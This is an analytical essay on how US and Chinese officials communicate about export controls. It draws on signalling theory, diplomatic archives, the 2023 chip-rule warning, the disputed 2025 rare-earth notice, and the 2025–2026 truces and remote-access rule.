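In *The Might of the Pen* (2003), Anne Sartori argues that governments have a reason to be honest in private because states deal with one another repeatedly. If others catch a state bluffing, they are less likely to believe it in the near future, when it may have more at stake. Trager explains that states in this model still bluff over issues that are worth the risk of exposure but not worth a fight.

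Regular meetings give a government more to lose by lying. Suppose that credibility is worth 1 to it at each future meeting, and that after every meeting there is an 80% chance of another. Future credibility is then worth 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, or 4 in total. If the other side always finds out, a lie is worthwhile only if it gains the government more than 4. With a 50% chance of another meeting, the threshold drops to 1, and at a one-off summit it is zero. In Sartori's model a lost reputation recovers over time, which weakens the deterrent. If the government loses its credibility at only the next two meetings, the threshold is 1.44 rather than 4.

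This is probably the best theoretical case for a regular channel, but it depends on both sides expecting the channel to last. The AI talks in Geneva had no second round, and China suspended military talks in 2022. The economic consultations had reached their eighth round by September 2026, so the officials in them have more reason to protect their credibility.

It also matters whether reputations belong to states or to individuals. Trager observes that international relations scholars usually attach them to states, while diplomats and those who study diplomacy often attach them to individuals. If they belong mostly to individuals, the United States lost much of the credibility its officials had built up with Beijing when those officials left office in January 2025. *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) does find that a state's past actions are closely connected to whether others later start disputes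 with it, but this concerns a reputation for standing firm rather than for honesty. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, finds that even that reputation has little effect when a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change from one dispute to the next.

Governments also reveal their intentions through what they demand and what they concede. Trager argues that a large demand is informative because the government making it risks losing a smaller concession that it could more easily have won. In 1859, faced with military activity by Piedmont-Sardinia near its border, Austria rejected a compromise in which both sides would pull back and insisted that Piedmont move first. The British ambassador concluded that Austria would not compromise, as Marcus Holmes recounts in Maddux, Hall and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-16* (2020), a set of reviews of Trager's later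 book on diplomacy. Threats can be informative for a similar reason. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) observes that states often build arms or look for new allies when they come to see another state as hostile, so a government that threatens them anyway is probably serious. Concessions can help too, because diplomats who admit that they would give way on one issue are more believable when they say they will not on another.

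Brian Rathbun, another reviewer, doubts that purely rational states would behave this way. He argues that a calm negotiator could ignore an outrageous demand and make a counter-offer, so the demand would carry no risk and convey no information. Trager replies that even a state that is not outraged may sensibly look for allies or strike first instead of bargaining if the demand convinces it that war is likely.

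When Washington refused to discuss export controls in Geneva, it risked losing the AI talks, which may have suggested to Beijing that the Americans valued the controls more than the talks. One meeting was enough to show that, but a regular channel with several subjects can reveal more about priorities, because officials have to choose repeatedly between, say, lower tariffs and easier rare-earth licences. Still, knowing how much a rival cares about its chip controls gives only a rough idea of when it will impose new ones.

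Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains international institutions largely by the information they provide. Governments that meet regularly under shared rules can monitor each other more easily, and those that cheat on one issue can lose cooperation on others. Their officials also learn how the other government works and what it is likely to do next. In an earlier article, Keohane argued that governments have more difficulty taking part in such arrangements if they close their decision-making to outsiders. If so, Beijing's secrecy makes its statements harder to believe even when they are true.

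This theory supports regular contact more strongly than the others do, because a summit leaves behind little of the staff, routine or shared record that Keohane had in mind. But a regular meeting is not necessarily much of an institution. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, identifies commitment and costly signalling as two main ways institutions might influence states. The AI Dialogue has so far done little of either. Both governments gave up almost nothing to set it up, and they have published no rules for it.

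### Where the theories fit badly

In the Crawford-Sobel model, the speaker always knows how severe the control will be. Real officials may be asked about a policy that is still undecided. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) relaxes the assumption by letting the speaker put effort into finding out, but no amount of research will uncover a decision that nobody has made. The official can give an honest forecast, such as a 30% chance of a new rule by March. If the rule then comes, the other side cannot easily tell whether the forecast was dishonest or just unlucky, and if it treated every such miss as a lie, officials would learn to say nothing.

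Honest statements also go out of date. Holmes points out that most cases in Trager's book concern what a state will do within days, weeks or sometimes months, so even a sincere statement about chip policy may be a poor guide to the next year's policy.

The model also has only one speaker, whereas Treasury and Commerce may have different biases, which could help the listener. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that a listener who hears from several speakers about several issues can in principle learn everything, because the speakers' biases differ. This requires each speaker to know the facts, and it would be harder if the White House told both departments to say the same thing.

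Unlike the one-off model, a reputation for honesty requires that the listener be able to check later whether a statement was true. "No new rule this quarter" is easy to check, but "We will be reasonable about licences" is not, unless the two sides have agreed on what counts as reasonable. Even notice can be hard to verify, and the dispute over China's rare-earth restrictions of October 2025 has probably damaged trust on both sides without settling who was honest.

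When a government's claims can be verified, its silence can also be informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. In the simplest of these models, a speaker with good news proves it, so the listener assumes the worst about one who stays silent. If both governments routinely exchanged licensing statistics, for example, a refusal to share one quarter's figures would be a warning. Regular meetings help by establishing a routine, without which nobody could notice a departure from it.

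### Evidence from diplomatic archives

Most tests of these theories measure whether a rival backed down, which is only indirect evidence of what it believed. Trager instead studied the Confidential Print, papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet and the monarch, between 1855 and July 1914. Trager recorded what officials concluded about the intentions of other European powers and the reasons they gave. About half of the conclusions came from diplomatic encounters, far more than came from military factors such as arms building. Threats from weaker adversaries were more informative, as Trager's theory predicts, because a weaker state risks more by making them.

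One half is probably too high an estimate of how much diplomacy mattered to Britain as a whole. Sartori notes in her review that Foreign Office staff are more likely to write about what they hear from diplomats, while military staff write about military matters. Officials also write memos to win arguments, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that persuaded them. Todd Hall adds that the European diplomats of the period shared rules and expectations that may not carry over to other settings. Relations between the United States and China may be one such setting, since the two countries cannot agree on what to call their AI talks.

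Katagiri and Min studied a more hostile relationship, the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, in which the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. They collected 3,977 State Department documents to track what Soviet officials said in private, 10,715 records of public statements, and 3,726 White House documents to track how American leaders interpreted Soviet behavior. From newspaper reports they identified 91 hostile acts, mostly the detention or halting of military convoys. They labelled about 1,900 passages by hand for whether each expressed Soviet willingness to use force or recorded a perception of it, then trained a statistical model to label the rest. They then tested whether White House documents showed more concern in weeks with more threats or hostile acts.

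Hostile acts had the largest effect. A private threat from a senior Soviet official had roughly half that effect, and the effect of public statements was too small to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to the fact that public statements address many audiences at once, so foreign officials struggle to pick out the part meant for them. This counts against the view that publicity makes words credible, at least in a long crisis full of speeches.

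Even the private threats had only a modest effect. One more private threat from a senior official raised the number of White House documents expressing worry by about 2 to 3% of the weekly average in the short term, and by 5 to 8% in the long term. The threats may not have caused all of that increase, since a diplomatic cable and a White House memo can both respond to the same event. This is less of a problem because the results were largely the same when Katagiri and Min compared White House documents with the previous week's signals.

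Whether a rival believes a message may also depend on who receives it. Keren Yarhi-Milo finds that leaders rely heavily on personal impressions when judging an adversary's intentions, while intelligence services put more weight on military capabilities. A good meeting between presidents could therefore change their minds without changing their analysts' assessments.

The archives are better evidence that private statements change beliefs than that they make beliefs more accurate. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, but he had withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May. An American official who took Soviet threats more seriously that winter may have forecast Soviet actions less accurately as a result. The Berlin study also measured alarm about the use of force, so it provides little evidence about whether Washington would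 have believed a private reassurance. An American official who told China that no chip rule was coming would be offering that kind of reassurance.

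## Advance notice of new export controls

A government gives advance notice when it tells the other government about a measure before publishing it. An authorized official tells a counterpart, who must recognize that the information matters and report it to the people who will choose a response. What they can do depends on how much the official disclosed and how much time is left. If they know only the date, they can draft a statement and brief their leader before the news breaks. If they also know which products the measure covers, they can estimate the damage and warn companies. With a draft text, they could argue for changes.

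The United States gave China advance notice of its October 2023 chip rules. China says it did the same before its October 2025 rare-earth controls, but the US Trade Representative denies this.

### The information exchange of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met in Beijing and agreed to launch an export control enforcement information exchange. The US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* describes the exchange as "a platform to reduce misunderstanding of U.S. national security policies". The ministers also created a working group on commercial issues that would meet twice a year, and promised to meet in person at least once a year. For the exchange, the readout gives only the date of the first meeting, 29 August.

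Matthew Axelrod, the top enforcement official at BIS, led the American side. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China*, much of the first meeting concerned end-use checks, in which BIS agents verify that a Chinese buyer has handled a controlled product properly. BIS had just taken 27 Chinese parties off its Unverified List of firms it has been unable to check, after completing checks on them. Raimondo said the Americans had also begun to clarify their procedures.

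The exchange was therefore about rules already in force. Axelrod's office enforces them, while a different assistant secretary at BIS handles export administration, including licensing policy. Kevin Wolf, who once held that second post, said the exchange, like similar dialogues under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, was meant to teach participants what American rules allow and prohibit. Akin's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by World Trade Online on US-China Dialogue* (2023) reports that Wolf expected better compliance to be the main benefit. Such an exchange could clarify existing policy but would not give advance notice of new controls.

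Raimondo also insisted that the exchange was not a negotiation. Chinese officials asked the United States to remove controls on some advanced technologies and withdraw President Biden's recent order restricting American investment in Chinese technology. Raimondo refused both, saying, "When it comes to matters of national security, there's no negotiation." Some congressional Republicans criticised the exchange anyway. Wolf replied that the United States was only explaining its rules and conceding nothing.

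Raimondo expected "several" more in-person meetings, but there seems to be no public record of a second one. In April 2024 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said the two sides had agreed to "give full play to the role" of the exchange, according to Export Compliance Daily's *First US-China Commercial Working Group Talks Tariffs, Export Controls* (2024). The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reported that Axelrod praised China that September for being more helpful with end-use checks, so officials probably kept in touch informally. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the exchange. In October 2025 MOFCOM referred to a "bilateral export control dialogue mechanism" with the United States, which may be the same body or a successor.

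China's equivalent channel with Japan is documented much more clearly. *Fifth Meeting of the Japan-China Export Control Dialogue* (2025), a notice from Japan's economy ministry (METI), gives the meeting's number, date and place and names the bureau of China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) that took part.

### The warning about the 2023 chip rules

On 2 October 2023 an American official said that Washington had told Beijing to expect an update to its chip controls. *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month* (Freifeld and Alper, 2023) quotes the official as saying that China expected the update around the first anniversary of the rules of 7 October 2022, "based on conversations with administration officials" in "recent weeks". Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023) reports that Raimondo and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen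 had also raised the coming changes on their visits to Beijing that summer, without giving precise details. The warning therefore seems to have come mainly from cabinet members on visits rather than through the exchange, which had met only once.

The American official said that technical work remained and that "final plans are not in place". Officials could therefore give an approximate date and say that the rules would tighten, but they could not have given final thresholds. They apparently did not share provisional thresholds either. Fortune's *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023) reports that, after the rules were published, a senior official said the government had not discussed their parameters with China.

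Under the 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence for sale to China only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it communicated with other chips. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers to stay within those rules. The rules of 17 October restricted both chips. They dropped the communication limit and added a test of performance density, roughly processing power per unit of chip area. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the density was at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* gives these figures and describes a "gray zone" of weaker chips that companies could sell only after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection.

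A Chinese official who knew only that an update was due in October could not have confidently worked out that result. News reports may have been more useful than the diplomacy. On 16 October, the day before the update was published, Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* reported that Washington would drop the communication limit and add a density test, though it did not have the figures. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that the United States had "even briefed" Chinese officials on the restrictions. This sounds like more than a warning about dates, but it is compatible with the senior official's statement if the briefings left out the parameters.

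The warning was roughly right about the timing, as the rules came out ten days after the anniversary. Without the warning, Chinese analysts who had no other information and thought the update equally likely in each of the next twelve months would have given October a probability of about 8%, for a squared error of 0.84 once the rules appeared. If the warning raised their forecast to 80%, the error would have dropped to 0.04. The real gain was probably much smaller, because the anniversary was an obvious date and Nvidia's finance chief had publicly discussed possible limits on the A800 and H800 in June. The warning would hardly have changed their forecast of whether the H800 would need a licence.

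The warning may have been more useful for showing Beijing why Washington was updating the rules. Beijing could easily have read an unexpected rule as a reaction to a recent quarrel or an attempt to spoil the summit planned for November, but it was harder to read an update that way when officials had mentioned it weeks earlier. Peter Harrell, a former White House official who did not know whether Washington had given a warning, said that doing so would be "a bit of an inflection point" for an administration trying to avoid misunderstood signals.

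Officials also wanted the anniversary to "establish a clear cadence", and Raimondo promised updates at least once a year. If BIS had kept to that schedule, companies and foreign governments would have had some notice of every later rule without further meetings. BIS corrected the rules in spring 2024, but the next major tightening came on 2 December, eight weeks after the anniversary. Most provisions of the 2023 rules were to take effect after 30 days, but a week after publication Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the licence requirement to its most powerful chips immediately.

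MOFCOM called the new controls "improper", urged Washington to lift them and said that Beijing would take "all necessary measures", without giving details. On 20 October China announced that exporters would need licences for several kinds of graphite, a battery material, from 1 December. It did not call this retaliation. The rule applied to every country, and some of the graphite was already under temporary controls, so it is unclear whether China was responding to the US controls. Xi still travelled to California in November to meet Biden. Beijing's reaction was mild by later standards.

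### The escalation of September and October 2025

By 2025 export controls had become part of the trade talks. In an account given in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the Chinese trade economist Cui Fan writes that the London talks in June were probably the first in which Washington responded to Chinese concerns about its controls. But BIS issued measures within days of talks. On 13 May, the day after the two governments announced a tariff truce in Geneva, it published guidance against using Huawei's AI chips. On 12 September, two days before talks in Madrid, it added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List. China opened two trade investigations the next day, one into American analog chips and the other into American measures against its chip industry.

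Accounts differ on what the Madrid talks settled. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) understood that China would speed up rare-earth shipments and that the United States would suspend planned trade measures. Cui describes a framework for dealing with TikTok and reducing investment barriers, but does not mention a promise to hold back new export controls. If there was such a promise, the two governments may have had different ideas of which measures it covered.

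On 29 September BIS published the affiliates rule, also known as the 50% rule. It applied the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they held a combined stake of at least 50%. If one listed firm owned 30% of a subsidiary and another owned 20%, the subsidiary needed the same licences as its owners, even though BIS had never named it. Cui estimates that the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. BIS issued it as an interim final rule that took effect immediately. No American official seems to have said that Washington warned Beijing in advance.

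*As the trade war resumes* (Lipsky, 2025) says Beijing saw the affiliates rule as a violation of the spirit of the Geneva truce. Trivium China reports that the American side regarded its measures after Madrid as small adjustments to existing policy. Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* calls the rule an "obscure rule change" and mentions experts who think BIS staff are more sceptical of China than Trump is. If the White House saw the rule as a technical matter, it may not have occurred to anyone there to warn Beijing.

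On 9 October MOFCOM announced several new controls on rare earths and related items. Its Notice No. 61, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China, including magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The notice also included its own 50% ownership rule. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), controls on rare-earth mining technology took effect immediately, while further controls on materials and equipment were to follow on 8 November and those on foreign-made goods on 1 December.

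Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an extra 100% tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November and controls on "any and all critical software". The dispute lasted until 30 October, when the two governments suspended the affiliates rule and the new rare-earth controls, as Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) reported.

### The disputed notice

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on 12 October that "we were not notified" of China's new rare earth export controls. Magnier's *US trade envoy Jamieson Greer calls China's new rare earths curb a "power grab"* quotes his account that the Americans learned of the controls from public sources and asked for a phone call, but the Chinese "deferred". Trump called the move "a real surprise".

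MOFCOM said the same day that it had used its export control talks with other governments to tell "relevant countries and regions" about the measures before it announced them, according to China Daily's *China defends rare earth export controls, urges US to manage differences* (2025). Two days later, the ministry said it had notified the United States through such a channel before the "implementation" of the measures. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level" on Monday* includes the full statement.

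China's 12 October statement refers to notice before the controls were announced but does not name a country. Its 14 October statement names the United States but refers only to notice before implementation. Most of the controls were not due to take effect until November or December, so for those controls the second statement could be literally true even if China sent the notice after publishing them. This reading is somewhat strained, because the technology controls took effect immediately and the ministry may have used "announcement" and "implementation" loosely. But the ministry did not say who had received the notice, when, or what it contained.

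Pekingnology suggests that someone on the American side received the message and did not pass it on to Greer. This is plausible because a channel for export controls would normally connect MOFCOM with BIS, and Greer runs a separate office. The officials who had set up the 2023 exchange had also left, and the federal government had partly shut down on 1 October. Greer may have used "we" to mean the trade negotiators rather than every American official.

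The notice may also have been too late or too vague for anyone to recognise it as a warning. If a Chinese official had said only that Beijing was about to improve its export control system, nobody in Washington could have foreseen a rule about foreign-made magnets. One of the two accounts may also be false, since MOFCOM wanted to look responsible and Greer wanted to portray the controls as an ambush. On the public evidence, perhaps the most likely explanation is that the Commerce Department received a message that contained too little detail to alarm the trade negotiators. A dated statement from the department about what it received would be better evidence than anything either side has published.

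Cui argues that Washington had no reason to be surprised, since it had ignored repeated public warnings. After the affiliates rule, for example, MOFCOM said that China would take "all necessary measures". But the ministry had used the same words in October 2023, and only the graphite licences followed. In terms of the cheap talk model, Beijing sent the same message before both mild and severe measures, so Washington could not tell from it which to expect.

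### What counts as notice

| | US chip rules, October 2023 | US affiliates rule, September 2025 | China's rare-earth controls, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before publication | About seven weeks, counting from Raimondo's visit | None known | Disputed |
| Level of contact | Cabinet members | None known | Export control channel, according to MOFCOM |
| Detail given | Approximate date and direction, no thresholds | None known | Not public |
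| Delay before taking effect | 30 days for most provisions | None | None to 53 days |
| Response | Protest, then graphite licences, with an uncertain connection | Rare-earth controls after ten days | Tariff and software threats the next day |

The 2023 warning went from minister to minister, so it was unlikely to get lost before reaching the people in charge. Ministers can give warnings this way only when they are meeting. A working-level channel is available more often and can carry more technical detail, but the official who receives the warning has to know whom to tell.

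Advance notice should at least identify the kind of goods or companies a measure will affect and roughly when it will appear, and it has to arrive early enough for the recipient to brief its leaders. The 2023 warning just about meets this standard, because Beijing knew that the update concerned AI chips and chipmaking tools and when to expect it, but a promise of "all necessary measures" does not. Notice does not need to include exact thresholds. Beijing would have learned most of what mattered about the affiliates rule from one sentence stating that BIS would soon extend its restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, although some owners might have used the time to reduce their stakes to 49%.

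Governments should also send each notice in writing to a named office, which should acknowledge it in writing. This would take almost no work, and a dated receipt could have shown whether China warned Washington before 9 October. It would also let each government check the other's record.

### Whether notice restrains the response

Beijing reacted mildly in 2023 to a rule it knew was coming and forcefully in 2025 to one that apparently surprised it. Two cases are far too few to show that advance notice made the difference. If Beijing reacted forcefully to half of all major American controls, with or without warning, the same pattern would appear by chance one time in four.

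The cases differed in many other ways. The 2023 rules tightened existing controls, while the affiliates rule multiplied the number of restricted companies overnight. CSIS expected a limited response in 2023 partly because of the warning and partly because China's economy was weak and Beijing did not want to deter foreign investors. By 2025 China also had better ways to retaliate. Its earlier rare-earth licensing had caused shortages at Ford that June, and Lipsky thinks this arguably pushed the two presidents towards negotiation.

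Hopes for a summit could explain both the American warning and China's restrained reply in 2023, but events in 2025 weaken that explanation. Trump and Xi were due to meet at the end of October that year, yet the United States still issued the affiliates rule and China still announced the rare-earth controls.

The rare-earth controls may not have been mainly a response to the affiliates rule. MOFCOM released several technical announcements only ten days after the rule, following a long public holiday, and Notice No. 61 needed State Council approval. The ministry had probably drafted much of the package earlier and may have added its ownership rule near the end. Lipsky suspects that Beijing was also anticipating a Supreme Court hearing in early November on Trump's power to impose tariffs. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, mentions votes in the US Senate on 29 September and possibly events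 related to Taiwan. Advance notice of the affiliates rule would not have changed any of these.

The tariff threat is even harder to use as evidence because the public record does not show whether MOFCOM notified Washington. If it did, notice failed to prevent a forceful response. If it did not, the case fits the theory that surprises cause escalation.

By December 2024 the United States and China had more than 20 dialogue frameworks, according to Gupta (2024), in *Trump's Return Scrambles Outlook*. On 2 December the Biden administration restricted another 24 types of chipmaking equipment, along with advanced memory chips, and added 140 entities to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports of several minerals to the United States. It does not seem to be public whether Washington had privately warned Beijing. Either the dialogues produced no warning, or the warning did not soften China's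 response. Biden had seven weeks left in office, so neither side had much to gain from protecting its working relationship with the other's officials.

Additions to the Entity List would make a better test than major chip rules because BIS makes them several times a year. Researchers could compare China's responses to similar additions made with and without notice, provided the governments kept records of their notices and eventually released them. The comparison would still be unreliable if officials gave notice mainly when relations were already good. Requiring notice of every addition would remove most of that bias, and researchers could then compare responses before and after the requirement began.

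## Truces that freeze export controls and what they leave uncertain

In a truce, each side promises to suspend certain measures, or not to add new ones, until a fixed date. Unlike advance notice of a government's plans, a truce can help even when a policy is undecided. If American officials are undecided about a new control, they have nothing to give notice of, but they can still promise not to impose it before January. The promise covers only what the two sides agreed on, though, and it is worth little if the officials who make it do not control those who write the rules.

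### The exchange of 30 October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, three weeks after China announced rare-earth controls and Trump threatened tariffs. Their negotiators had settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. Each government agreed to suspend its newest export controls for about a year.

On the American side, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a final rule suspending the affiliates rule, which had extended the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries. The suspension took effect on 10 November and was to run until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension". If BIS did nothing, the affiliates rule would then come back into force automatically. Washington also suspended port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding, and kept an additional 24% tariff on Chinese goods suspended.

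China paused the export controls it announced in October 2025. They covered rare earths as well as certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also suspended its port fees, an additional 24% tariff on American goods, and its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

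China also eased restrictions on 27 American companies and other entities, 16 of them under export controls and 11 on its unreliable entity list. For the 16, the suspension replaced a ban on buying dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) with a licensing system. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, explains that exporters must still apply for a licence to sell them these goods. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) says it will approve applications that meet the requirements.

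Many trade restrictions stayed in force. The United States kept its 2022 to 2024 chip controls and the Entity List. China kept the rare-earth licensing it had introduced in April 2025, a 10% additional tariff, and a ban on dual-use exports to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes this ban as the first clause of the 2024 minerals notice. The White House said at the time that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, and that these would in practice remove the controls imposed since 2023. MOFCOM did not repeal the April rules, and a year later American officials were still complaining that magnets arrived too slowly.

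The truce therefore froze one autumn's measures but left chip policy open to change. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened that policy. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences covering the H200 and similar chips. A Chinese analyst who took the truce to mean that nothing would change would not have expected this.

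### The extensions to January 2027

On 23 September 2026, after meeting He Lifeng, Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce, to 10 January 2027. He told Fox News that they had discussed whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm products. The short extension kept up the pressure for a bigger deal and for more purchases of those products.

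The legal texts came much later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 9 November, the day the old suspension was due to end. China published most of its extensions the same day, one day before its own suspensions ran out. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that MOFCOM extended the suspension of the minerals ban on 24 November, three days before that suspension was due to end. For nearly seven weeks, a company that depended on the affiliates rule staying suspended had to rely on Bessent's word because no regulation had been published.

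In early December 2026 all of these measures remained suspended:

| Measure | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| US measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | 9 November 2026 | 9 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, industrial diamonds and batteries | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
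| China's restrictions on 27 American entities | 10 November 2026 | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's port fees on US-linked ships | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's additional 24% tariff | 10 November 2026 | About 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

China's suspension of its minerals ban expires 17 days after the other suspensions. Analysts thought its timing roughly matched that of the truce, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The gap would let Beijing see whether Washington renews the affiliates suspension before deciding about gallium. It may not be deliberate, however, since China extended each of its suspensions by about two months and the one on minerals had started later.

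### What an expiry date does to a forecast

A truce makes policy easier to foresee before its expiry date but harder to foresee around that date, because both governments have to decide at about the same time whether to continue it.

The Brier score from the earlier example can measure the size of the effect. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), and lower is better. Suppose that without a truce Beijing faces a 10% chance each month of a harsh new American control, which gives an expected score of 0.09. If a one-year truce cuts that chance to 1% in each of the first eleven months but has a 30% chance of lapsing in the twelfth, the expected score is about 0.01 in each of the first eleven months and 0.21 in the last, an average of 0.027 over the year. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on the exact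 figures.

With a two-month truce, every second month is an expiry month. If the chance of a lapse were still 30% each time, the average score over each term would be 0.11, which is worse than having no truce. If renewal had become routine and the chance were only 5%, the average would be 0.029, nearly as good as a one-year truce. A two-month truce does as well as no truce when the chance is about 22%. The autumn 2026 renewals all went through, which suggests the chance was well below 22%, although one round of renewals is weak evidence.

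This arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of truces, since a quiet period improves the score even if Beijing learns nothing. It also treats a lapse like any other new control, although a lapse is in one way much less surprising because the text of the returning rule is already public. Chinese companies know what the affiliates rule requires and when it could return, but not whether it will.

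The length of a truce matters to companies because a manufacturer that wants to sign a two-year contract for magnets cannot rely on a promise that ends in five weeks. It may instead stockpile before each expiry date, which raises demand when supply is most in doubt. Congress's annual votes on China's tariffs are a discouraging precedent, because repeated renewals did little to calm exporters.

Governments nonetheless have reasons to want short truces. A nearby deadline lets each side threaten to withhold renewal, and it forces ministers to settle issues they would otherwise put off. It also makes retaliation easier. Ten days before the November deadline, Stan (2026) pointed out in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that Beijing could restore the minerals ban without a new law or announcement by letting the suspension lapse.

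The suspensions could continue indefinitely unless one government gave, say, 90 days' notice that it wanted to end them. Many arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause of this kind, usually with a longer period. This would keep most of the leverage, because either side could still threaten to leave. It would also remove much of the uncertainty, because the other side would have three months to respond and nobody would have to guess in early January whether a notice was about to appear in the Federal Register.

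### The remote access rule of November 2026

The truce's hardest test came a week after the first extensions, on Monday 16 November, when BIS filed an interim final rule for public inspection. Trump left for Asia the same day to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) concerns Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If the data centre takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau will review applications case by case.

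"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS already uses for single chips. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading company uses to train a new model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading chips over several sites that work as one.

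The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the data-centre requirement. Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States.

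Press reports differ on the dates. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect immediately. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences. Under its text, the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies before publication. To continue, they need a licence by about 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January. Both dates fall after the main truce deadline, so the negotiators will have to decide on the next extension before they know whether BIS will amend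 the rule or how strictly it will apply it.

### Whether the rule broke the truce

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that the rule deviated from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

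The United States argues that the rule only closes a way around existing controls. A supplier already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia. If the same company could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre owner without a licence, the control did not achieve much. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", and its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing circumvention.

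That is a good argument for the rule but a weaker one for the claim that nothing new had happened. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not subject to export controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. So the Chinese companies that rented chips abroad were mostly acting within American law. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's current assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

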